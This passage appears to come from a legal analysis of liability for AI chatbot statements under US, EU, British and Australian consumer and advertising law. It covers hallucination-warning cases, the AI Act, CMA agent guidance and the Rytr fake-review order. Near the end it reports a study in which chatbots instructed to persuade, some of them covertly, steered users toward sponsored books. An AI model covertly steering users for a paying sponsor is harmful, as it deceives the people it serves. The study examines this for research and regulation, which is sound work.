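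Whether the government can require a notice then depends on its content. It can probably require "We recommend heaters from companies that pay us," which is a plain fact. "We put equity ahead of accuracy" is an accusation the developer disputes, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient rule for factual disclosures to a notice on a contested subject. The proposal's origin makes this second kind of notice harder to defend. A related executive order from July 2025, on the AI that federal agencies buy, lists ideas such as critical race theory and systemic racism as objectionable, and courts may treat a wish to suppress particular ideas as evidence of unconstitutional motive.

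Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that the government could instead require developers to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. These prompts already exist, so no company would have to declare an ideology. The idea is sound but incomplete, because a developer can also steer a model through training, which the prompt would not show.

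### Applying the distinction

The coat shop has the weakest free-speech defence. Its chatbot described the terms of a sale to a customer who was deciding whether to buy. If a court held that generated text is not speech, the First Amendment would not apply. If it held that the text is speech, the chatbot's description would be misleading commercial speech, which has no protection. The shop's defence fails either way, as would Aesthetify's if an American court heard its case.

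The FTC can act against the developer of a general assistant for advertising a false hallucination rate or hiding a sponsor. It would have great difficulty acting against an answer that gives the wrong boiling point, because the answer proposes no transaction. Private negligence claims also raise free-speech concerns. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers of a mushroom encyclopedia relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher, partly because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes. A developer can cite that decision, although the publisher had only printed somebody else's book and the developer's own model wrote the answer.

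Statements to investors and financial clients are easier to regulate. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among the communications that government may regulate. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), it held that the publisher of general investment newsletters did not have to register as an adviser, unlike people who tailor advice to a client's circumstances. A chatbot that recommends a fund after asking about a client's savings and age is closer to the second group. *Chiles* complicates this a little, because the Court held that a state cannot avoid strict review of a rule against particular viewpoints by calling the speech professional treatment. But that case concerned talk therapy, and a ban on misleading clients about a fund's risks does not take sides in a debate of that kind.

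## How do consumer laws in the EU, Britain and Australia apply?

Outside the United States, free speech rarely decides a dispute over what a chatbot told a customer. European human rights law also protects commercial expression, but it leaves governments wide room to ban misleading sales claims. In the EU, Britain and Australia, the harder question is whether consumer law covers a false answer. It plainly does when a shop's chatbot invents a refund right, but it may not when a general assistant gives a wrong answer. Australian law probably covers more of these general assistant answers than European or British law does.

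### The EU's ban on unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets largely uniform rules, which each EU country enacts in its own law. The Hamm judges applied Germany's version of these rules to Aesthetify's chatbot. The directive defines a commercial practice as conduct by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers". Products include services and digital content, and the rules apply before, during and after a sale.

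A misleading action contains false information, or otherwise deceives the average consumer, about a listed subject such as price, the product's characteristics or the consumer's rights. It must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. These include decisions to buy, pay for, keep or return a product. A misleading omission leaves out information that the average consumer needs for such a decision, or presents it unclearly or too late.

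EU consumer law assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that this consumer can still have cognitive biases that impair decisions. Companies will therefore find it harder to argue that a sensible customer would have doubted a fluent, confident AI answer.

Whether an action is misleading does not depend on how careful the company was. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, which the hotels had promised it by contract but then failed to provide. The Court of Justice held that the advertising was misleading if it met the directive's definition, even if the agency had done everything that professional diligence required.

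*UPC Magyarország* (2015) is even closer to a chatbot's mistake. A Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period his bill covered, so he cancelled too late and owed money for a service he no longer wanted. The Court of Justice held that the directive applied even though the company had made an honest clerical error, only one customer was affected, and he could have worked out the right date himself. On that reasoning, the directive would cover a refund promise that a chatbot invented for a single coat buyer. The FTC would probably not bring a case over such a promise.

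### A wrong answer as a sales practice or a faulty product

If a general assistant gives a user the wrong boiling point for a solvent, one could argue that the answer is part of the developer's supply of the assistant to consumers. In *Gelvora* (2017), the Court of Justice gave that argument some support by applying the directive to debt collection long after the original sale. *Kirschstein* (2019), however, concerned a Belgian business school that awarded master's degrees without authorisation. The court held there that a rule on who may provide a service does not regulate a commercial practice, which suggests a distinction between how a company sells a service and the service itself.

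The solvent answer is probably part of the service. It describes nothing for sale, and the user buys nothing because of it. She might keep paying for her subscription because she believes the assistant is reliable, but in that case she is misled by what the company said, or did not say, about its reliability.

An answer that recommends a product is closer to a commercial practice, though the developer can argue that it resembles a newspaper publisher. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice refused to apply the directive to the publisher of a free German paper that had printed paid articles without labelling them as advertisements, because the articles promoted other companies' products and were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the paper. A developer that takes money to have its assistant favour one heater has a weaker defence. Since 2022 the directive has banned traders from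 providing search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking, and a court could treat the assistant's list of heaters as search results.

If an AI-generated answer is part of the product, the user can challenge the product's quality. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires digital content and services to match the contract and to have the quality and performance that are normal for their type and that consumers can reasonably expect, given the company's advertising. The directive applies when the consumer pays. It also covers many free assistants, because it applies when consumers provide personal data instead of money and the company uses that data for more than running the service or obeying the law.

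A single wrong boiling point would rarely breach this standard, because every comparable assistant makes some mistakes. An assistant that is wrong far more often than its rivals, or than its advertisements suggest, might breach it. Because the standard depends partly on how comparable products perform, an error rate that was normal in 2024 could be a defect in 2026. For a continuous service, the company must prove that the product met the standard during the period in which the consumer noticed the problem, which helps users who cannot inspect the model.

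The remedies are modest. The consumer can first demand that the company fix the service, and then claim a price reduction or end the contract. A user who pays nothing has no price to reduce, so their only further option is to end the contract. The directive leaves damages to national law.

Product liability might apply if a wrong answer injures someone, but European law has so far not treated bad advice as a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

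The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but its preamble excludes information. A developer will argue that its assistant's answer is information, like the horseradish column, and an injured user will reply that the software that composed the answer is defective. The user's argument is better when the assistant gives the same dangerous advice repeatedly, since that points to a fault in the system. The directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial loss, so it would not help the coat buyer.

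### Italy's cases over hallucination warnings

Italy has looked at what developers tell consumers about hallucinations in general, which avoids having to assess individual answers. Its competition authority, AGCM, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 and published the notice in June. It alleged that DeepSeek had not sufficiently informed users that its models could hallucinate (AGCM, 2025).

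BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* explains that the authority treated the choice between one company's AI product and a competitor's as a transactional decision under the rules on unfair practices. Consumers need to know about the risk of hallucinations to make that choice. The authority therefore did not have to prove that any particular answer was false or that anyone had relied on one. The theory also covers a company that makes no claims about accuracy. DeepSeek offered its service for free and had not advertised in Italy beyond posting news on its own social media channels.

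DeepSeek replied that no developer can eliminate hallucinations. It said it reduced them by training on several datasets and by letting its models look up sources. It also pointed to its existing notices. A line under the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar one appeared in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Both were in English, even for people who wrote in Italian.

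In December 2025 the authority accepted commitments from DeepSeek and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. It also promised similar notices on the sign-up page and inside answers on sensitive subjects, and a translation of its terms of service, which the authority described as the first national adaptation of DeepSeek's site. The company had 90 days to make these changes, and the commitments have no end date. Breaches can bring fines of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of business for up to thirty days.

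DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, using specialised question-and-answer pairs in post-training and prioritising authoritative sources when the model looks up information. The authority welcomed this as a step toward fixing the cause of the problem, but considered the notices and translations sufficient by themselves. The decision sets no target rate or test, so it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had broken this promise.

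The French developer Mistral contested its case more strongly. It argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that its help centre had a page on the subject, and that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when Mistral began promoting its assistant, Le Chat, with the telecoms company Iliad. In its February 2026 decision, AGCM (2026) did not rule on these arguments because Mistral had also offered commitments. Mistral promised notices, clearer terms and an Italian version of its website, but did not promise to improve the model. On phones, the notice contains only a warning of possible errors and a link to more information.

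A third case involved NOVA AI, an app from the Turkish company Scaleup that gives access to several other companies' chatbots. BDK Advokati reports that the authority found NOVA AI had no hallucination warnings. Scaleup agreed to add them and to make clear that its app neither combines nor processes the chatbots' answers, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

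None of the three decisions establishes that silence about hallucinations is illegal. Mistral's argument about common knowledge also remains open, and it has some force against a theory based on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well-informed. However, a consumer who knows that chatbots sometimes err still doesn't know how often a particular one does. The notices the authority accepted don't provide that information either, and a consumer who reads the same warning on every assistant can't use it to choose between them.

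The cases also exposed a dispute between two Italian regulators. The communications authority, AGCom, claimed that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. The competition authority tested the comparison by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song of that name, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The competition authority concluded that DeepSeek searches the web only when a user turns that function on and asks something that needs a search. It added that consumer law still applies to services covered by the Digital Services Act.

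### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose their use of AI but hardly regulates what the AI says. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The only exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. Companies that publish generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

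These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although a late amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of them, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

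The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, include helpdesk chatbots among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. The Commission interprets the exception for cases where this is obvious narrowly, using the average consumer standard from EU consumer law. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is the word "assistant" or a general notice that a website uses AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more easily misled, as in financial advice or complaints handling.

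The coat shop could comply with Article 50 and still be liable for its chatbot's false refund promise, as under Utah's disclosure rule. Article 50 leaves other disclosure duties in place, and the ban on unfair practices applies alongside it.

One part of the guidelines is relevant to attribution. Under the guidelines, AI agents should disclose on whose behalf they are acting, for example when they make bookings or negotiate contracts. Once an agent has told a customer that it acts for a company, the company will struggle to disown what the agent says next.

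Article 50 requires a chatbot's "provider", often its developer or supplier, to ensure that users are told it is a chatbot. But a company that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name can also be the provider. Aesthetify might therefore have had to ensure this disclosure itself if its contractor built the chatbot for it.

### Britain's 2024 Act and the guidance on AI agents

Britain adopted the EU's rules on unfair practices while it was a member. It has since re-enacted them, with changes, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair trading took effect on 6 April 2025. The definitions of misleading actions and omissions remain close to the EU's, but the British Act expressly covers conduct relating to the promotion or supply of another trader's product. This makes it easier to apply than the EU's rules when an assistant falsely praises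 another company's heater. It still does not cover a false answer about a solvent's boiling point, unless a court treats each answer as part of the supply of the assistant.

The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, order it to compensate customers and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the High Court. Previously, the CMA had to take the company to court, and the civil courts could order the company to stop but could not fine it for the original breach. The CMA doesn't have to prove carelessness, although careful testing would probably reduce the fine.

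In March 2026 the CMA published a research report on AI agents and consumers, together with guidance for businesses. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) concludes from them that the Act applies to AI agents' actions just as it applies to people's. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected the comparison with employees for private law, but this matters little under the Act, because a business breaks the Act by misleading customers itself, which it can do by supplying false information through a chatbot.

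The guidance advises businesses to tell customers about the AI if that might affect their decisions, to test agents before launch, to monitor them for hallucinations and to correct faults quickly. In one of its examples, an agent that processes refund requests sometimes ignores the company's own extended returns policy, and the guidance advises the company to refine the agent's instructions. Like the coat shop's chatbot, which promised customers a right they did not have, this agent misleads customers about their rights, in this case by denying them one they do have.

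The CMA also asks for a "human in the loop" who actively checks that an agent is making correct decisions. Nobody can check every reply from a live chatbot before the customer reads it, and in its examples the CMA asks only that someone with suitable experience regularly review conversations. These reviews can reveal a recurring false statement, but too late for the first customer who believed it. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, so a business that follows all of it can still break the law.

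Another example describes a service that asks customers what they want and uses an AI agent to recommend the cheapest matching deals. The CMA says the results should be accurate and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. An assistant that recommends heaters does much the same thing, so a developer that hid a manufacturer's payment would face legal trouble in Britain even without a theory about what users expect of AI models in general.

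### Misleading conduct in Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids conduct "in trade or commerce" that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. The conduct need not be connected with a product, a transactional decision or even a consumer. In *Parkdale v Puxu* (1982), the High Court, Australia's highest court, explained that a company that acts honestly and reasonably can still engage in misleading conduct.

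The main limit on section 18 is that the conduct must be in "trade or commerce". In *Concrete Constructions v Nelson* (1990), a foreman wrongly assured a building worker that some grates were securely fixed, and the worker fell. The High Court held that this was not conduct in trade or commerce, because it was part of the company's building work and not its dealings with customers. A commercial assistant's answer to a user is part of the developer's dealings with a customer, so the wrong boiling point could well fall under section 18. European and British law probably do not treat it as a misleading practice.

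The developer could rely on an exemption for businesses that provide information, which exists mainly so that newspapers and broadcasters do not breach section 18 whenever they report something false. No Australian court appears to have decided whether a company that sells generated answers qualifies. If it does, the answer about the boiling point would be exempt. The exemption would not help the coat shop, because it does not cover a publisher's statements about goods it supplies. It also would not help the developer that takes a manufacturer's money to promote a heater.

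In *Google v ACCC* (2013), Australia's High Court unanimously held that Google had not made the misleading statements in sponsored links on its search pages. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had sued Google over these links. For example, a user who searched for the travel agency Harvey World Travel could see an advertisement with that name in its headline that led to its competitor STA Travel. The ACCC argued that Google had made the statements because its system produced the page in response to the search. The court disagreed because the advertisers had chosen the words and the links, and ordinary users would have understood that Google was only passing on the advertisers' messages without endorsing them.

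That reasoning protects a company that carries another person's statement, however sophisticated its software. It offers little protection to a developer whose model writes the statement, because no advertiser chose the words. An assistant that quotes and names a website, or displays a labelled advertisement next to its answer, is closer to Google's position in 2013.

In *ACCC v Trivago* (2020), by contrast, the company's own algorithm produced the misleading impression. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, told consumers it would help them find the best price. Its algorithm chose which offer to display most prominently for each hotel, giving great weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago per click. The Federal Court found that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in about two thirds of the listings. In 2022 it ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

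Even if every price on the page had been correct, the order in which Trivago presented them would still have misled consumers. The court used expert evidence to compare what Trivago had promised with what its algorithm did. The same comparison is the most workable approach to the example of the heater with a hidden sponsor, and it required no special rule for AI. *Trivago* is less useful for hallucinations, which occur without any design to favour somebody.

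The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (October 2025) examined whether AI requires changes to the law and found that the law, combined with other legislation, can still protect consumers. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, AI systems' autonomy, opacity and ability to learn may increase the risks, but rules based on general principles can adapt to them. MLex's *Australian consumers well-protected from risks of AI-enabled goods, report finds* (2025) reports that the review rated Australian protections as equal to, and in some cases stronger than, those of the EU, Britain and Singapore.

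The Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the remaining proposals as a "handful of minor changes" to clarify businesses' obligations, on which the federal government would consult the states and territories. It is reasonable to expect minor changes to be enough for the coat shop, which section 18 already covers. But no Australian court has yet tested section 18 on a general assistant, and it is uncertain how far the information exemption reaches, which a clarifying amendment could settle.

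### Fault, penalties and who may sue

A regulator in any of the three systems can stop a misleading answer without proving fault. The differences begin when somebody wants money.

EU countries set most penalties themselves. Italy's authority can fine a company up to €10 million for an unfair practice, while Germany relies mainly on injunctions that consumer associations and competitors obtain, with fines for disobeying them. For infringements that harm consumers in several countries and that authorities tackle together, the maximum must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. British fines can be far higher because the CMA counts worldwide turnover. In Australia, the ACCC has to ask a court for a penalty. Section 18 carries none, so the ACCC must prove a breach of a more specific provision, such as the ban on false statements about a customer's rights. In 2022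 Parliament raised the maximum to the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit the company gained (or 30% of its turnover during the breach, if the court cannot calculate the benefit).

Individual consumers have the broadest claim in Australia, where anyone who loses money through misleading conduct can recover it without proving negligence. So can a business that loses customers to a competitor's false statement. A court can reduce the damages if the claimant was careless, as someone who acted on a surprising answer without checking it might be. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers individual remedies for unfair practices, but each country can set conditions. Germany requires intent or negligence, so the coat buyer would have to show that the shop should have prevented the false promise.

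The coat buyer is best protected in Britain. Under rules from 2014, which the 2024 Act preserved until ministers replace them, a consumer who bought something because of a trader's misleading action can reject it within 90 days and get her money back, as long as she has not used it up. She has this right even if the shop was careful, although the shop can defend itself against a further claim for damages by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. She could therefore return the worn coat for a full refund after 60 days, which is more than the chatbot promised her. These rights apply against the trader that sold the product, so someone who buys a heater on the false advice of an independent assistant could not use them against the assistant's developer. British law also gives competitors no claim for damages under the Act.

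## Who answers for advertising that an AI writes or places?

A company can usually read an advertisement before the public does, whereas a chatbot composes its answer while the customer waits. Advertising rules in the United States and Britain therefore require an advertiser to hold evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, a duty that lawyers call substantiation. The duty is hard to meet when software writes or assembles a different advertisement for each viewer.

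### Evidence before the claim

The FTC established the US rule in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, which concerned a sunburn treatment. An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim when it makes the claim. How much evidence it needs depends on factors including the product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing. Consumers assume that advertisers have grounds for their claims, so making a claim without grounds is deceptive.

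British advertisers must hold documentary proof of objective claims before publishing them, under rule 3.7 of the CAP Code, the industry's rulebook for non-broadcast advertising. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry funds, enforces the Code. A heater manufacturer that advertises "warms a small room in ten minutes" without testing the claim breaks the rule, even if a later test proves it right.

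The evidence must also support the claim as viewers understand it. In June 2025 a Google advertisement for the clothing retailer Superdry offered "a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". It ran on Performance Max, Google's system for automated campaigns, which sent people to different product pages depending on their searches. Superdry had certificates for products on some of those pages, and 64% of the items it bought contained sustainably sourced material. In *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (December 2025), the ASA found that consumers would take the claim to cover every product over its whole life cycle. Superdry had no evidence for that broader claim.

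If a model writes new text for each viewer, the advertiser can't collect evidence for the claims beforehand because it doesn't know what they will be. Automated prices can also leave an advertiser without evidence. The ASA ruled against Hilton for advertising rooms "From £68" and "From £59" through an automated feed. According to Hotel Management Network, Hilton could not show how many rooms were available at those prices.

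An advertiser could limit the software to claims the advertiser has already proved. This solves most of the problem, but two accurate headlines can imply something false when combined. "Tested in our laboratory" followed by "Save on your heating bill" suggests that the laboratory measured the savings. A system that shows any three of fifteen approved headlines, in any order, can produce 2,730 advertisements.

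Automated systems also tend to favour wording that attracts customers, which may be the hardest to prove. Mondaq's *UK ASA rules unqualified sustainable fashion Google ads misleading* warns that AI tools may push brands toward less compliant claims for this reason, and that brands cannot use this as a defence.

### From the prompt to the screen

Suppose the heater manufacturer uses an AI writing tool to draft an advertisement aimed at people in small flats. The tool writes that the heater "cuts heating bills by 30%", a figure nobody gave it. The manufacturer's advertising agency polishes the sentence and uploads it to an advertising platform. The platform's software adds a picture from the manufacturer's website and selects who sees the advertisement.

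The manufacturer is responsible for the claim in both countries, even if it did not know that the tool had invented the figure. In the United States, the agency is also liable if it helped prepare the advertisement and knew or should have known that the claim was deceptive, as a federal appeals court held in *Doherty, Clifford, Steers & Shenfield v. FTC* (1968). The agency should question a precise saving that has no source. Under the CAP Code, the advertiser has primary responsibility, but agencies, publishers and other suppliers are also expected to comply.

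In the United States, a platform that only displays an advertiser's words has a good defence under Section 230, which covers other people's content. That defence is weaker if the platform's own software wrote the words. The argument that cleared Google over its sponsored links in Australia is weaker in that case too.

The company that supplied the writing tool never dealt with the public, so its liability in the United States depends on rules about helping others to deceive. The FTC reconsidered those rules in the Rytr case.

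### British rulings on automated and AI-made advertisements

The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* states that the CAP Code applies however an advertisement came about, and that advertisers remain responsible for AI output and automated campaigns. The ASA had already applied this principle in March 2023, when it held the clothing brand Stripe & Stare primarily responsible for an advertisement. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Performance Max had picked a sexualised photograph of a young woman from the inner pages of the brand's website.

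The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld a complaint against the online clinic Phlo over a search advertisement headed "Weight loss Injections". British rules forbid advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, and all weight-loss injections are prescription-only. According to the ASA's *Phlo Technologies Ltd* ruling, Phlo said that Google's software had generated the headline from the user's search. Google replied that the software used content from Phlo's website and that advertisers chose whether to use this format. The ASA did not decide who was right about the source of the words.

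Phlo had chosen an automated format, but Golden Vape, an e-cigarette seller, told the ASA that it had never run or approved any advertising on Google. A shopping website called Shoparade had created the advertisement for its product. Osborne Clarke's *Vape escape* reports that the ASA accepted that the seller had not authorised the advertisement but still held the seller responsible. On this reasoning, a seller could be responsible for advertising that somebody else's AI system wrote about its goods. This is less harsh than it would be if the ASA could impose fines. The ASA told Phlo and Superdry not to repeat their advertisements, and it can refer persistent offenders to other authorities.

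In cases about AI-generated images, the ASA has considered the impression the advertisement gives. WiggyDog advertised a robot puppy with footage that, according to the ASA, appeared to show "real and/or AI-generated" puppies. A voice-over said the toy had fooled a vet. In March 2026 the ASA upheld 22 complaints without needing to establish how the seller had made the footage, because the seller provided no evidence that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog.

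In September 2026, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld a complaint against the betting company Midnite over a TikTok advertisement with an AI-generated man who appeared to be under 25 (Evans 2026, *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*). British gambling advertisements may not give a prominent role to anyone who seems under 25. The marketing partner that made the advertisement argued that the man was not real and so had no age (Tupikova 2026, *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*). The ASA pointed to his "casual and youthful presentation". The ASA was surely right, because the rule concerns how old a person looks to viewers.

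Clear rules on responsibility are of little use if nobody can find the advertiser. Henry's Boots advertised a closing-down sale by an elderly-sounding craftsman, using AI-generated pictures of him. Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA upheld all its challenges to the advertising, including one to the claim that Henry had made the boots by hand. The seller never replied and is named in the ruling only as "Person(s) Unknown".

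Advertisers in Britain have no general duty to label AI-generated advertising. The ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* advises companies to consider whether the audience would be misled without a label, and whether the label would clarify the message or contradict it. Telling viewers that an influencer is AI-generated can prevent a false impression. But if an AI-generated picture exaggerates the effect of a face cream, labelling it as AI-generated will not correct the exaggeration. RPC's *The Advertising Association’s 2026 GenAI guide* explains that the association's voluntary *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) also recommends basing disclosure on the risk of harm.

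### The US rule on fake reviews

Reviews persuade people because they appear to come from other customers, and generative AI makes them easy to fake. The FTC unanimously adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. A business that buys such reviews about itself breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that they were false. The rule also bans certain undisclosed reviews by company insiders and paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative.

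The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from businesses that knowingly break its rule on fake reviews, which it can't do for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act alone. A shop that has a chatbot write fifty reviews from invented customers clearly breaks the rule. The rule covers a business that "creates" a false review, but its text leaves unclear whether the company that supplied the chatbot does so.

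### The Rytr case

Rytr sold a general AI writing service with a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024, a month before the new rule took effect, the FTC accused the company of violating Section 5. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint alleged that the feature produced genuine-sounding reviews from very little input and that some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of them. The FTC claimed that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers with fake reviews.

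In its complaint, the FTC argued that Rytr gave others the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC's outgoing majority approved an order banning the company from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use those to write false advertisements. He warned that treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud could strangle the technology "in its cradle".

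A year later, Ferguson was chairman. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the FTC to review its past orders and remove those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes as its first action under the plan. Rytr consented, so nobody defended the original order.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for helping others deceive: it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr described none of them. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. The complaint did not allege that anyone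 had published a false review, or that Rytr knew or should have known of one. The unfairness argument also failed, because the complaint did not show that injury was likely or that it outweighed the tool's benefits.

The lack of evidence of published reviews is a strong reason for setting the order aside. Ferguson's comparison with pencils is weaker, because a tool that produces a detailed review from a few words has to make up details, which a pencil doesn't do. An honest customer who publishes the draft without checking it may publish something false.

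In the heater advertisement, the writing tool invented the 30% saving and supplied it to a seller, which looks like giving sellers deceptive marketing material. But the FTC wrote that the complaint did not allege that Rytr "itself created deceptive marketing material", only that customers might have used its tool to do so. It thus treated the user as the creator. The Munich judges took a different view of Google's AI Overviews, but Google published those itself, while Rytr gave users drafts they could change.

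A supplier of a general writing tool therefore faces little risk of action from the current FTC unless it promotes the tool for deception or ignores signs that customers are using it to deceive. If its records show one account generating thousands of reviews of the same product, and it receives complaints that they are appearing online, the FTC could argue that the supplier had reason to know of the deception. The set-aside order does not bind courts, state attorneys general or later commissioners. Britain is stricter. Its 2024 Act treats offering services that facilitate fake reviews as always unfair.

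### Sponsored results in assistants

Google introduced advertisements in AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults using the free version or the cheap Go subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced their launch in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August.

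OpenAI chooses advertisements by matching them with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to advertising. It labels them as sponsored, separates them visually from the answer, and excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Its promise that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers is a factual claim about its own product, so it too requires evidence.

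*Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising industry body NAI, examined these labels in May 2026. It found a link explaining personalisation with one advertisement but not with another. A menu beside a Hilton advertisement let users ask ChatGPT about it. A reply about the hotel would be a generated statement prompted by an advertisement, and it is hard to say whether users would take it as an independent answer or as part of the advertising.

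A paid recommendation can be a hidden advertisement even if every sentence in it is true. The FTC's 2015 policy, quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), treats advertising that people cannot recognise as deceptive if it misleads them into thinking it is independent or impartial. Under this policy, an assistant's recommendation of a heater is deceptive if it was made because the manufacturer paid, unless users can easily tell. A labelled advertisement next to an answer that payment did not affect is not deceptive in this way.

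The ASA applied a similar rule to trustedguide.org, a website that advertised its "Top 5" vacuum cleaners as "expert-tested", and upheld a challenge that the site had hidden its commercial intent. The ASA also applies its usual standards to advertisements within AI services, according to Mondaq's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025*.

Payment could also change the order of the products or how enthusiastically the assistant describes them. Software can detect advertising text inserted into an answer, but *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that this does not show it can detect subtler framing. A regulator with access to the system could ask the same questions with and without the sponsor's instructions and compare the answers.

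### Do users notice?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. To measure detection, the researchers calculated what share of the books each participant identified as promoted really were, gave zero to anyone who noticed no bias, and averaged the scores.

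| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbots described sponsored books warmly and at length, and gave the others short descriptions or added warnings about them. They rarely fabricated anything outright, so a rule against false statements would miss most of the steering, but a rule against hidden advertising could cover it.

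The evidence on labels is less certain than that on persuasion. The labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The 5.7-point difference in sponsored choices between them was not statistically significant, but the margins of error are consistent with labels reducing those choices by about 12 points. The detection score is also hard to interpret, because participants who saw a label may not have considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased. All participants chose cheap books in a single session, so the results may not apply to heaters or medicines.

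ChatGPT's advertising, as OpenAI describes it, is closer to the chatbot with neutral descriptions, which did not sell significantly more sponsored books than the search page. That result suggests that keeping payment out of the model's instructions protects users better than a label does. Salvi and colleagues propose requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims.

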